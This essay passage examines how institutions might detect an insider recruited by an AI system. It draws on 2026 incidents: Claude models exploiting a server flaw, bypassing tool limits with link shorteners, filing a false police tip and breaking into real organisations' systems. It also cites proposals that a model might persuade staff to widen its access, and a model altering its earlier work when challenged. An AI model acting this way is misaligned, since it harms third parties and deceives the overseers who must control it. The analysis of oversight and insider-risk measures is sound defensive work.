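Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local governments. Anthropic said the known cases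 had minimal effect. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

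The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did no harm because the department's system had marked it as spam and no homicide investigator saw it. As in Maclean's case, most of the delay came before the institution knew there was a problem, although a tip sent through a web form is a much smaller matter.

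Anthropic took longer to find a more serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

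Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute without stopping would have needed more than 17 years to do the same. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The AI Security Institute took about three days to detect the attack on a software project during its own tests.

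These were technical incidents. Investigators had to work out what a machine had done, and they could tell the victims without ruining anyone's career. An accusation against a colleague is harder to handle, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how long handling one would take.

### The recorder in the conference room

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television two days earlier. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked for OpenAI since July 2025, of installing it.

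ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how OpenAI investigated Alfozan, the arrested employee. The room had no camera when the device was placed there, but cameras elsewhere had recorded him nearby about half a dozen times in September. He had no authority to use the room. OpenAI used its own AI models to examine the device and work out where it had come from. It also added a camera, which filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television. The company reported the matter to the FBI and fired him. According to the complaint, he had also used a productivity tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and had left a second recorder in an unattended bag with his identification.

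If 30 September counts as the date of the warning, Alfozan lost his access within nine days, since the FBI arrested him on 9 October. John King lost his in about eight days. In both cases the employer had specific information and could easily do without the suspect. OpenAI also had physical evidence and did not need to decide whether to believe a witness. But it found the recorder before it saw any significance in the visits to the corridor or the questions about meeting rooms. With only those clues, it would have been in roughly MI5's position in 1940.

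CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claims that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and infant son. The complaint did not explain what he meant to do with the recordings, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A court released him on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked a judge on 25 November to send him back to custody. The hearing was due on 3 December.

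Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports the FBI's claim that the suspect in the alleged plot used the chatbot to work out how to plant the device. On this account, the chatbot was his tool and did not recruit him.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to an Associated Press report of October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

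The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared and what permission they had. A company has to be able to enforce rules about secrets, as the recorder in the conference room had just shown. But an employee who is deciding whether to report a colleague may know only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after a dispute over what they told an outside body. The law might not help him either, because California's AI act protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company who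 can deal with the problem, and METR is neither. Anthropic found its missed incident while preparing transcripts for the same evaluator, so discouraging such contacts could leave other incidents undiscovered.

### What insider-risk specialists propose

Some security specialists now want institutions to treat AI systems as possible insiders. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", although AI models are now used on classified military networks. They recommend testing each model under the conditions it will be used in, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm if the model evaded both. They also want rules on which behaviours disqualify a model and how to withdraw its access.

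All of these measures apply to the model. An employee whom the model had deceived would already fall under the older rules, because the official definition that Pistillo and colleagues quote covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The proposal does not connect an investigation of the employee with one of the model, so investigators might not ask which AI system the employee had been talking to or whom the model had persuaded.

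In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) start from personnel security, the practice of managing risks from trusted staff. Martin used to run the British government body responsible for advice on it. They divide protection into checks before an organisation trusts somebody, checks afterwards, and foundations such as a healthy culture. The later checks include confidential channels for colleagues to report unusual behaviour, and Martin and Mercer suggest that something similar could work for AI systems.

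Martin and Mercer also discuss cases close to that of the recruited employee. They warn that an AI system might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it could not do its job otherwise, and that AI could help human insiders avoid detection. They classify insiders partly by how far an outside actor, such as a hostile state, directs them. An investigator could easily extend this to insiders directed by an AI system, but Martin and Mercer do not develop the idea or say how to treat a manager who has been persuaded.

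A trial exercise shows how easily a safety assessment can overlook the influenced employee. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI coding agent at an imaginary robotics company. They aimed to keep the chance of unacceptable harm over three months below 1 in 10,000. They allotted half of this to harm involving human malice, which they left to a separate case, and split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming by the AI.

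An agent might persuade an engineer to approve dangerous code. The harm belongs under scheming if the engineer means well, but it might belong under malice, which the exercise left out, if he knows what he is doing. Barrett and colleagues assign each harm to its dominant cause, but they acknowledge that they had not tested this rule on mixed cases. When they compared their work with British guidance on human insiders, they found that they had not considered whether the agent might exert a malign influence over employees. The omission is telling because the exercise was specifically about scheming, though an unfinished case for an imaginary company cannot show what real companies overlook.

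Researchers at AI companies have at least begun to describe how a model might try to recruit staff. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic includes "steering a human coworker" among examples of a model pursuing its own motivation against instructions. It suggests that developers can use cases such as "coaching a human proxy" to measure similar failures and build safeguards. This might help a company notice a model trying to recruit someone, but the company would still have to decide what to do about an employee who had agreed.

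### Would the old causes of delay still apply?

There is no confirmed case of an AI-recruited insider to examine, so any answer is an inference by analogy with the Soviet cases and the incidents of 2026.

Vague clues and a lack of corroboration should cause less delay now than they did then. Nobody traced the copies of the secret paper that Krivitsky recognised, but a modern company's computers can record who opened a file. Conversations with an AI system may also survive word for word, whereas Bentley could only describe what she had said to her agents. Anthropic, for example, could look back in August at what a model had done in January.

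Stored conversations have limits as evidence. Investigators must search the right conversations, which Anthropic at first did not do. An employee may use an account that his company cannot see, as the engineer at OpenAI allegedly did with his wife's chatbot. Mythos 5 altered its earlier work when challenged in the AI Security Institute's test, although Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four break-ins. Even a complete transcript may be ambiguous. If a model asks for wider access and an engineer grants it, that could be recruitment or routine work.

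Institutions could easily distrust a witness as much as they did in 1939. Berle thought Chambers seemed like a crackpot, and an employee who claims that a colleague is working for a machine may seem like one too. AI-written reports could make this worse. The Philadelphia police were right to ignore Claude's tip, but a department that receives many such messages may start to ignore real ones.

Trust in the accused is now a bigger problem, because colleagues may trust the AI system as well as the employee. Martin and Mercer point out that people may rely too heavily on a model that is usually right and so miss a rare but damaging lie. A record of being right could help a system under suspicion, much as Felix Frankfurter's good opinion helped Hiss.

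Commercial dependence could have a similar effect to the wartime alliance with Moscow, though it is not an exact equivalent. A developer that withdrew a successful model would lose customers and revenue, and might help a competitor. Governments also have something to lose. According to Pistillo and colleagues, more than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the American military's AI service. King's superiors could replace a temporary clerk within days, but an institution that had reorganised its work around an AI system would find it harder to do without.

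In the spring of 1940 nobody at MI5 had the job of finding Maclean, and a report about an AI-recruited insider might similarly be nobody's responsibility. Martin and Mercer complain that personnel security staff mostly do not think about AI insiders and that AI experts mostly do not think about insider risk. A security team might therefore treat the report as a question about a model, while the model's developers treat it as a personnel matter. Legal deadlines help only once somebody has recognised an incident.

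Kim Philby received reports about Soviet defectors because he was the obvious expert, and AI systems are becoming the obvious experts on large collections of text. Claude reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models, and OpenAI's models helped to trace the recorder. Both uses were sensible, and nothing suggests that any of these models misled anyone. But if an institution used the accused system to sort complaints or search for evidence, that system might receive the accusation before any person read it. California's act requires companies to share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except with an officer or director whom a report accuses. It has no rule about keeping a report from an accused AI system. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check one another, which would help if the models did not share the same faults. When a report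 accuses an AI system, it would be safer still for a person to read it first, on a system that the accused model cannot reach.

Secrecy could also cause delay, though for different reasons. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected by its models, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was reasonable, but it makes similar cases harder for others to recognise. Investigators may also prefer to watch a suspect before acting. OpenAI apparently gained useful footage by letting the engineer return to the room, but MI5 lost Maclean while watching him. A model with access to many computers could do a lot of damage while investigators watched it.

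The law may be less useful than it was against King. American economic espionage law applies only to people who intend to benefit a foreign government or know that their offence will do so, and an AI system is not a foreign government. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to open a file does not exceed authorised access under the main computer-crime law just because his motive is bad. An employee who stole model weights could still face charges, but one who granted an AI system's request within his own authority might have committed no crime. The company could move him to other work anyway, as the Foreign Office did with King's colleagues, without waiting for a prosecution that might be slow to come.

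Institutions do have one clear advantage over their predecessors, because they can switch an AI system off. The AI Security Institute stopped every run within an hour of its alert, and Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations without deciding which were dangerous. Suspending a model harms no innocent person's reputation, so the standard of proof can be much lower than for suspending an employee. Suspension would work less well if the model had already copied itself elsewhere. It also would not change the mind of an employee who believed in what he was doing, and he would still have his pass, his passwords and perhaps the authority to switch the system back on.
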